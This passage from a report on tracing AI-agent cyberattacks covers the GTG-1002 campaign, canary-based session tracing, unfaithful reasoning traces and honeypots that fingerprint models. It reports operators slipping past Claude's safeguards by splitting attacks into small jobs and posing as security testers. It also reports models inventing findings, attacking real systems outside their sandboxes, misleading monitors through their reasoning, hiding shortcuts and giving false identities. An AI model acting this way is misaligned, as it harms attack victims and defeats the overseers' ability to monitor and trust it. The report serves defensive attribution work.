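| --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's logs of what the agent did on its systems | The victim, and anyone it shares them with | The same people |
| The session log and files on the operator's machine | The operator, and anyone who seizes the machine or finds it exposed | The same people, and the log may include the full reasoning |
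| The provider's account details, requests, replies and reasoning | The provider, and authorities with a legal order | Nobody, because no such record exists |

The provider sees only what passes between the harness and the model. This normally includes the results of each command, which the harness sends back to the model, but not anything the operator does by hand. Some companies host open-weight models for paying customers, so an attacker using an open-weight model may also have a provider.

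### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic started from the accounts and had to work out whom they had attacked. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

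The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was therefore about 1% to 14%. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a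 ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. Anthropic's estimate is plausible for carrying out the attacks, but it leaves out much of the work that made them possible.

Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, such as credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. Both the operators and Anthropic had to check its results. Counting break-ins from Claude's own reports would have given too high a number.

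Klein linked the group to China through overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and through targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs added weaker evidence. The group mostly worked from 9 am to 6 pm, took weekends off and seems to have done nothing on one Chinese holiday. These were presumably the hours of the people who chose the targets and approved each stage. The holiday is more informative than the weekends because fewer countries share it, although a single quiet day could be a coincidence.

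Klein said there was other evidence that he couldn't disclose. In its public attribution, Anthropic named a cluster and a country but no agency or person. A provider may know exactly which accounts carried out an attack but not who used them, because people can register under false names.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but convenience would also explain the choice. The North Korean group behind the Sony attack also used American email and social media accounts for years.

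### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as server addresses and file signatures that other organisations can use to search their own records for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and said existing products could already detect the tools involved. In a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he also suggested that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to make them public.

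That answers the complaint about defence, but only for organisations inside the agreements. It doesn't help anyone else check the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's output had been. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security specialist who refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The article also casts doubt on the value of the automation, given that so few of the attacks succeeded.

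Indicators such as server addresses could have confirmed that a break-in happened and perhaps linked it to an earlier Chinese campaign, but they couldn't have shown what share of the work Claude did. Only Anthropic and the operators have records of that. Independent investigators would need access to the provider's logs, as Wijk and colleagues later had at OpenAI.

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but the entry relies almost entirely on Anthropic's report, so it isn't a second source. Anthropic has continued to identify groups in this way. Malpedia, a reference site on malware and hacking groups, lists 37 group labels from the company's September 2026 report, though a label only means that Anthropic has grouped some activity together.

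### How a victim could ask the provider

Anthropic noticed GTG-1002's activity itself. If a victim notices an agent first, they have records of the attack but don't know which provider to ask, and the provider couldn't easily pick out one session among all those running at the time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the victim's records to the provider's session, using a canary, a distinctive detail that somebody plants where the agent will read it.

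1. **Plant.** An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly picks a set of canaries and puts them in something the agent is about to read, such as a web page or a reply to its message.
2. **Ask.** The authority notes when the agent read the material. It sends the canaries and a short time window around that moment to each participating provider.
3. **Search.** Each provider searches the requests its models received during the window and scores every session by how many of the canaries it contains.
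4. **Return.** The provider ranks the sessions that score above a threshold. It can then warn or suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

The Hugging Face credentials among the files of OpenAI's agents worked much like a canary, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

The simplest canary is a random string, such as a made-up reference number. In the tests, a search recovered every string planted in a conversation or in a server's responses during hacking exercises. The provider's search takes little computation because it only looks for an exact match. But ordinary software can lose the string before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page, and an attacker can have all incoming text rewritten.

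For attackers who do that, Chocron and colleagues instead use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a page. Many sessions have any one of these properties, so the provider looks for a combination. In the main comparison, they planted five properties and required three matches for conversations and four for the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after the attacker rephrased all input | Found after the attacker rewrote known properties | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
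| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The attacker in the fourth column knows the full list of possible properties but not which five the authority picked. For conversations, that was enough to defeat the method most of the time. The researchers argue that the rewriting also hurts the attacker, because it damages information the agent needs. In separate hacking exercises with six planted properties, the rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. The researchers didn't measure this loss at the same settings as the table, so it isn't clear how much performance an attacker would lose to get the 19.2% result.

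The error rate in the last column may be the bigger problem. If 10,000 sessions were active during the window, a rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false matches as well as the right one. If the agent came back and read a second set of canaries, only about 13 sessions would match both times by chance (10,000 × 0.036 × 0.036), provided the errors were independent. They may not be, because a session that happened to contain many of the properties would tend to match twice. With nine planted properties and a stricter threshold of six matches, the error rate for conversations fell to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches in 10,000, but the search then found only 79.0% of the marked sessions.

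A list of 20 accounts gives an investigator a good place to start, but it is a poor reason to suspend anyone. A random string that survives is much better evidence, because an innocent user's session is very unlikely to contain it.

The method requires the provider to keep logs that tie each request to an account, search them at an authorised party's request, and keep that request secret from the customer. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and not working with the attacker. That limits the method considerably against state hacking groups, because a provider in the group's own country might refuse a foreign request or pass it on to the group. The authority also has to predict what the agent will read, which would be easier on a honeypot because the defender controls everything on it.

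The researchers used synthetic conversations, saved web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises rather than a provider's real logs. Their hacking agent ran on a fairly small model. The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model themselves. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose key the attacker stole.

### What written reasoning leaves out

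Once a provider finds the right session, it may be able to read the model's reasoning trace, a kind of record no human hacker leaves behind. The trace is good evidence of what the model wrote, but it may not explain what the model did. Researchers have tested directly whether it does.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models admit to using hints about the answers that researchers slipped into test questions. A model counted as using a hint if the hint changed its answer. The Brazilian business magazine Exame gives the results in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for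 those answers.

Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, so the 25% and 39% figures probably make the reasoning look worse than it was. Leaving out a hint is different from lying about it, but the omission can matter just as much to an investigator. If an agent chose a target because of something in its instructions, its reasoning might never mention them.

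### Testing a stated belief

Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic said the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

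Anthropic had first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled a result as real in about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in the other 27%. Some of the gap must exist because the copies were asked and the original model was not. But even among the actions where the original model classified the result either way, it classified it as real less than 2% of the time.

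In the resampling test, Anthropic rewound the session to earlier points, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue many times. One of these points came just before the model committed to uploading the package. With the original evidence, the model wrote in about 11% of the continuations that its target might be real. With stronger signs of a real system, it wrote this in 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of the continuations in both cases.

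If the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. Weakening it made no clear difference until the evidence was impossible to misread. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief therefore had some effect, but the model carried on even while openly doubting it.

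These are edited replays in which another Claude model supplied some of the computer's responses, and the early part of the session already contained questionable behaviour for the model being tested to continue. The same flaws affect both versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage.

The same method supported the written reasoning of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model wrote that it had permission because the company, though real, was part of the exercise. That stated reason predicted its behavior in the replays. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's systems about two thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless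 reading, and an explicit instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

An investigator can't tell these two cases apart just by reading the traces. Resampling requires the model as well as the log, so an investigator usually needs the provider's help if the model is hosted. If the model is open-weight, anyone who recovered a full session log from an attacker's machine could do the resampling themselves. In this respect, an attacker without a provider might leave better evidence.

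The replays also bear on whether agents would follow opsec rules. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the hosts named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Chen had found that models broke rules only after a summary had removed them. But Mythos 5 still had the reminder in its context, so an agent may neglect an instruction mid-task well before losing it.

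### When the reasoning persuades the reader

Anthropic also ran the Mythos 5 session through an automated monitor that checks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed. References to a simulation in the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. The reasoning had also misled Anthropic's staff, who reached a similar conclusion in July.

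The UK AI Security Institute got a comparable result in a simulated security task. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the violations by another OpenAI model when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the monitor got worse or how many records the comparison covered. The two models come from the same family and may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better.

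Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In a third Anthropic incident, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system and eventually wrote that it had recognised a real company. The monitor caught the case because of what the model wrote, and flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. Exame mentions other tests in which reading the reasoning helped. An investigator could have one reader judge the actions alone and another judge them with the reasoning, then look closely at the cases where the two readers disagree.

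Some of the misleading text in a state hacking group's traces would come from the operators. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms. If Claude repeated this in its reasoning, the trace would be evidence of their cover story, not of their employer. An operator could also try to get a model to write misleading reasoning on purpose. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores unusually high on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning.

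### Training that hides shortcuts

A provider can also make its models' reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

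Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, so the model hadn't become more honest in its work. If those signs track the true number, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so anyone who counted only the shortcuts it admitted would have seen a fall of about 10% instead of a 26% rise.

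In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

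Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than earlier models. The essay *astra is hard to monitor* attributes this partly to the model's ability to do more without writing any reasoning. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, but investigators may not be as lucky with later agents.

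### A record that exists, one that is read and one that is true

A provider's log can help an investigator only if it still exists when they request it. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs for a limited time, and state hacking groups often stay hidden for months or years. A canary wouldn't help if the request arrived after the provider had deleted the session.

The important part of a log can also go unread for months. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. In the wider search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A person reading one a minute without stopping would have needed more than 17 years. Models will therefore do most of the reading, but the Mythos 5 case shows that one model's reasoning can lead another model not to raise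 an alarm.

Reasoning traces and logs may contain false statements. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 session to ask about possible harm, the model sometimes admitted a small chance of harm. When asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. Both answers would be genuine log entries, but at least one can't be an honest account of what the model believed. Claims about events are easier to check than claims about beliefs. If an agent wrote that it had stolen a working password, the provider's log could prove that it wrote this, and the victim's login records would show whether the password worked.

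## Identifying a model from its behaviour

A victim can't rely on an attacker to leave a server open, or on a provider to search its logs. It may have only its own records, which show what an agent did but not which model it used. When Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, it still didn't know which model the agents ran on. Unit 42 could name DeepSeek and Hermes Agent only because the operator's home folder was public.

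To fingerprint a model or harness, researchers record how known ones act in some situation, then look for the closest match to the unknown one. A match can identify the model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or the harness, such as Hermes Agent, but not the operator, because thousands of unrelated people may be running the same model in the same harness.

### Decoys that ask for a name

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built honeypots that identify an attacking agent while it tries to steal something. The title comes from a Bible story in which people gave away their origin by pronouncing "Shibboleth" as "Sibboleth". The researchers assumed that a defender can't question the agent and sees only the requests it sends and the commands it runs on the honeypot.

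One decoy poses as a server that holds access keys for a set of electricity substations. It uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting AI programs to tools, and works like this:

1. The agent tries to connect. The server refuses until the agent states which model it runs on. MCP has a real, optional field in the same place, so the request looks routine.
2. The server rejects placeholders such as "test-model" and a list of retired models that agents often name. Its error message describes the format it wants but never gives an example, because agents copy examples.
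3. The agent asks for the keys. The server first requires several pieces of writing, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each must be at least 80 characters long.
4. After the last piece, the server releases the keys, which are only bait.

The defender ends up with a stated name and a sample of the model's prose. The other decoys collect different evidence:

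| Decoy | What it poses as | Evidence it collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP | A server with substation keys | Model name, written justifications |
| A2A | A desk that approves technical changes | Model name, harness name, written plans |
| SSH | A machine that runs automated jobs | Model name, harness name |
| Fleet | A controller for a failed software update | How the harness handles secrets, delays and parallel calls |

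A simpler approach would be to plant a message on the server telling any AI agent to identify itself. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with five models, and it produced no true names in 30 runs, while the MCP decoy got the right name in 14 of 15. The planted message also gave the game away. In the 21 runs where they could judge the agents' reactions fairly, every agent recognised the message as a manipulation attempt, and 12 went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. (They excluded runs in which the agent had discovered that the machine's name contained the word "trap".)

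Claude Opus 5 did much of the design work, including writing the decoys. Other agents attacked them, judged whether the results could be used to tell the models apart, and suggested changes. After each attack, the researchers questioned the attacking agent as its operator might, for example by asking whether it had suspected a honeypot. A published decoy becomes less useful as attackers learn to recognise it, so it is important to be able to produce new ones easily.

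### One attacker, 41 names

The agents were surprisingly willing to name their model, but many also named models they weren't. One agent, running Grok-4.6 in Hermes Agent, first told the MCP decoy it was OpenAI's GPT-4o. About two and a half minutes later it sent three requests with no model name, which the server refused. Less than a minute later it gave its real model name, then four others within 0.4 seconds. Two of those were older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the other two was a name taken from the decoy.

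The model never gave its true name again. Over the whole run, it tried to open a connection 123 times under 41 different names, counting spelling variants of a name as one. It called itself GPT-4o in both its first and last attempts.

Most runs were less chaotic. Across the three decoys that ask for a name, 31% of runs contained at least two different names and 32% contained at least one false one, but only 7% contained nothing but false names. The agents declared a name more than once in 80% of runs, which overstates their inconsistency because the decoys caused much of the repetition. The A2A decoy requires a name with every message, and the SSH decoy refuses the first two complete answers.

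The false names are poor evidence of which model is lying. Thirteen of the 15 models in the evaluation at some point claimed to be the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that some models learned from other models' output. Either way, the models seem to have used the names as filler, since an agent that needs a valid name to get past a server will try one that has worked for other people.

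This makes the errors easy to filter. Agents almost never borrowed the name of another model in the test, so the researchers could discard placeholders and retired models and take the first plausible name left. That rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name the agent gave. It found the true name in all but one of the runs that contained it. However, if an attacker did use a model on the discard list, the rule would discard the right answer.

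Without such a rule, an investigator who found a single declaration in a log would have about an even chance of blaming the right model, because only 49% of all the declarations named the model that was running. Human operators also lie about their identity, but Guccifer 2.0 kept claiming to be Romanian. Dozens of names from one attacker in a few minutes are good evidence that software is guessing, even if they don't reveal which software.

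### What the writing adds

When the declared name is missing or false, the decoys still have the agent's prose. Pasquini and colleagues break each text into runs of two to five characters and give more weight to the rarer ones. They average the results for each attack and choose the known model whose stored average is closest. The more complicated methods they tried did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

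To test this, they ran 15 models in three harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode). They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each attack had one of seven goals, such as finding weaknesses, copying sensitive data or getting in without being noticed, and each goal was worded in five ways. They tested the classifier on familiar conditions, then on a new harness, and then on a new goal.

| Evidence | MCP decoy | A2A decoy |
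| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared name alone | 88% | 90% |
| Writing alone | 36–45% | 51–54% |
| Name, or writing if there is no valid name | 90–91% | 92% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of test. Guesses based on the writing alone are right about half the time at best. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing clearly contains evidence of which model produced it, but it adds only two or three percentage points to what the agents volunteer. The combined figure of 90% to 92% depends mostly on agents telling the truth about their model at least once.

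Some models are also much easier to recognise than others. The classifier identified Grok-4.6 from its writing in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%. The sample leaves out many of the strongest commercial models because they refuse to carry out attacks. Pasquini and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work.

### Agents with orders to lie

Any operator who knows about these decoys can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models on the A2A decoy. They instructed each model never to reveal its identity and to give one of three false names whenever asked.

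The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. Identifying models by the names they gave was 95% accurate without the instruction and 8% accurate with it. Accuracy barely changed when models were identified by their writing, falling from 81% to 77%.

The 81% isn't comparable with the 36% to 54% in the main evaluation. The main evaluation covers 15 models, seven goals and several harnesses, and some of its results come from goals or harnesses that were new to the classifier. The later test covers six models with one goal on one decoy, each in a single harness, and the classifier already had samples from every model, goal and harness. The choice of models probably explains little of the gap, because in the main evaluation the same six averaged 53% from writing under familiar conditions, against 49% for all 15. The single goal and harness may have suited the classifier.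 The drop from 81% to 77% is more informative, because both figures come from the same six models doing the same job.

That small drop shows that a writing style is still recognisable when the name is hidden. Nobody told these agents to write differently, though, so the style might not survive a deliberate attempt to change it. When a chatbot rewrote learners' essays in the experiment by Uluslu and colleagues, much of the evidence of the learners' native language disappeared, and a model's style could be as easy to remove.

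Pasquini and colleagues suggest trusting the name an agent declares only if writing samples from that model are available, and otherwise identifying the model from its prose. This raised the combined accuracy on agents that gave a false name from 8% to 79%. However, the rule worked because all three false names belonged to models for which the researchers had no samples. An agent that claimed to be one of the other models in the test would have passed the check.

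The experiment is also a rare direct measurement of whether agents follow an instruction to hide something. They failed in 8% of runs, which is a poor record for a simple rule that the researchers had put in the agents' standing instructions. If each of 30 operations had an independent 8% chance of revealing the model's name, the chance of at least one failure would be about 92% (1 − 0.92³⁰). The failures may not be independent, though, and revealing a model's name is much less damaging to an operator than revealing a home address.

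### How a harness shows itself

Many harnesses edit a command's output before the model reads it. One reason is to hide passwords and keys, and each harness has its own rules about what counts as a secret. The fleet decoy uses this by leaking three credentials in a log:

| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode and Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole |
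| Token in two parts | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Token in three parts | Shortened | Shortened | Whole |

The agent can log in with any of the three credentials, and every harness leaves at least one intact. If the agent logs in with the two-part token, the harness probably isn't Hermes Agent. If it tries a shortened version, the punctuation in the middle can show which harness shortened it.

The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about 20 harnesses to find their time limits, and a connection that closes after 30 seconds matches only one of them. The decoy also gives the agent several machines to check. Some harnesses run such checks at the same time and others one after another, so the defender can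 see whether the requests overlap.

Together these tests identified the right harness in 92% of runs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four candidates. In 44% of runs the evidence was conclusive, and the identification was always correct. In another 47% the identification was correct but relied on behaviour that the model could have caused itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Three of the six failures also relied on such behaviour, and the other three were sessions too short to show anything.

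The result for Claude Code is less certain because Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in it, so the decoy may have been partly detecting the model rather than Claude Code. Software updates could also change any of these settings. Even so, this evidence resembles the keyboard setting that Remote Desktop passed on for APT1's operators, because the software reveals it automatically and the agent has no reason to notice.

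### What the defender has to control

Other methods report higher accuracy, but some of them give the defender powers that a victim wouldn't have.

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) have the agent copy awkward strings, such as a reference number containing an invisible character, into a tool that accepts only strict formatting. Models divide text into tokens differently, so one model can copy a string correctly where another makes a mistake. The tool then returns an error and the agent tries again. The smaller of two Llama 3 models often cut the string short and got stuck, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting. The first error alone was not enough to distinguish the two models, but the sequence of repairs was enough 93% of the time.

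When agents were asked to copy 50 strings, AgentTrace identified which of six models was running in 96% of trials, even though the researchers had told five of the models to claim to be GPT-4o. With one string, the figure was 65%. The models are all fairly old, and the defender has to give the agent its instructions and see every failed attempt. That suits a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but the victim of an intrusion is unlikely to be able to make the intruder copy the strings.

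The same objection applies to *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent small programming jobs on their own computer, such as fixing a bug when the first test run fails because of a temporary fault, and recorded whether it checked its work and how it recovered. Their method identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the harness.

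A website owner needs much less control to identify an agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site with small obstacles, such as a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. They sent six web agents through it 30 times each, along with 30 people. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical network traffic, and a classifier that used only the details of their encrypted connections never identified Google's. But mouse movements and keystrokes were enough to distinguish all six agents from one another and from the people with 100% accuracy.

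Three of the six agents in Kang and colleagues' study ran on the same OpenAI model, so the study distinguishes agent products rather than models. Every agent followed the same instructions on the same site, and the researchers didn't test whether the classifier would still work after a software update. *FP-Agent* (2026), a similar study of seven browsing agents, found that accuracy fell when the agents behaved in ways missing from the training data.

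Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify models from their clicks, scrolls and pauses on ordinary websites. They distinguished 14 models within one harness, with a score of up to 0.96 (1 is perfect) for the easiest. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A defender therefore needs samples from each harness, but doesn't have to know which one an attacker is using. The defender also needs time to watch, because the average score within one harness was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

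| Method | What the defender must control | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasquini and colleagues | A decoy that the agent wants to get into | Model and harness |
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's instructions and tools | Model |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's tasks and the computer it works on | Model, if the harness is known |
| Kang and colleagues | A website the agent visits | Agent product |
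| Lugoloobi and colleagues | A website the agent visits | Model, if the training samples cover the harness |

Only the decoys in *Say Shibboleth* were tested against agents that were trying to break in. An intruder might still behave like an ordinary visitor while looking around a website, and trying to hide may not help. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) could tell six web agents from people and from each other using only network and browser details. They found that tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, presumably because the disguise didn't match the agent's other details. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer failed for the same reason.

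### Unknown models and false matches

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which the correct model was always one of the candidates. Real attackers can use a model whose behaviour nobody has recorded, and new models come out constantly. The writing classifier in *Say Shibboleth* has no "none of these" option, so it always picks the closest match among its candidates, even if the true model is missing.

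When Pasquini and colleagues put some of their decoys on the internet, one of the first agents they caught appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness made by DeepSeek. Their tests had included neither the model nor the harness. A declared name can reveal a new model like this one, whereas the writing classifier would have identified it as a different model.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem by leaving some models out of their reference data and allowing the method to return "unknown". The method then correctly identified known models in only 71% to 76% of cases and misidentified unknown models as known ones in 12% to 15%.

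At those rates, most of the names the method gives could be wrong if unrecorded models are common. Suppose only 10 of 100 attacks use a recorded model. With a success rate of 73%, the method would name about seven of them correctly. With a false match rate of 12%, it would also wrongly name a recorded model in about 11 of the other 90. Wang and colleagues used a different calibration to cut the false match rate to 2.5%, but the share of recorded models named correctly fell to 59%. In the same example, the method would then give about six right names and two wrong ones, which is much more useful to an investigator who can accept more answers of "unknown".

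A model that is easy to recognise can also be hard to flag as unknown. Lugoloobi and colleagues found Seed-2.0-Lite the easiest model to identify when they had samples of it. When they left those samples out, their classifier did worse than chance at flagging the model as unknown in three of four sets of tasks.

False matches can also be deliberate. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, and they didn't test their own method against imitation. A state hacking group able to train models could in principle plant a fingerprint, as Lazarus planted Russian words, but that would be a lot of work for a clue that points only to a product.

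### From a model to a person

Even a perfect fingerprint of a model does little to narrow down the people behind an attack. Identifying one model out of 15 gives at most log₂(15), or about 3.9, bits of information, and each bit halves the pool of candidates. Identifying one person among the 1.2 billion who use OpenAI's products each week would take about 30.2 bits.

The methods make mistakes, so they provide less information in practice. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other 14 models, its answer provides about 3.1 bits on average. At 45% accuracy, roughly what the writing alone achieved on the MCP decoy, it provides about 0.8 bits. Identifying which of four harnesses is in use adds at most two bits. Identifying both the model and the harness without error would provide 5.9 bits. If every combination were equally popular, that would still leave 20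 million of the 1.2 billion people.

A match is more useful when investigators already have a short list of suspects. If they suspect eight groups and know that only one of them uses a certain unusual harness, a match could identify the group responsible. But attackers tend to choose popular tools. If one in five uses the same model and harness, two unrelated break-ins could easily share that combination, and treating the match as a link would merge separate groups into one cluster.

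Model fingerprints can also make one group look like several, because an operator can switch models in a moment. The operator whose folder Unit 42 found had four AI tools. UglyGorilla used his nickname for years, but an operator might change models before the next release.

A model's name may be most useful to a victim for working out which provider to ask about the account behind an attack. If only one company serves the model, the victim can ask that company, but an open-weight model might have run at any of several hosting companies or on the attacker's own computer.
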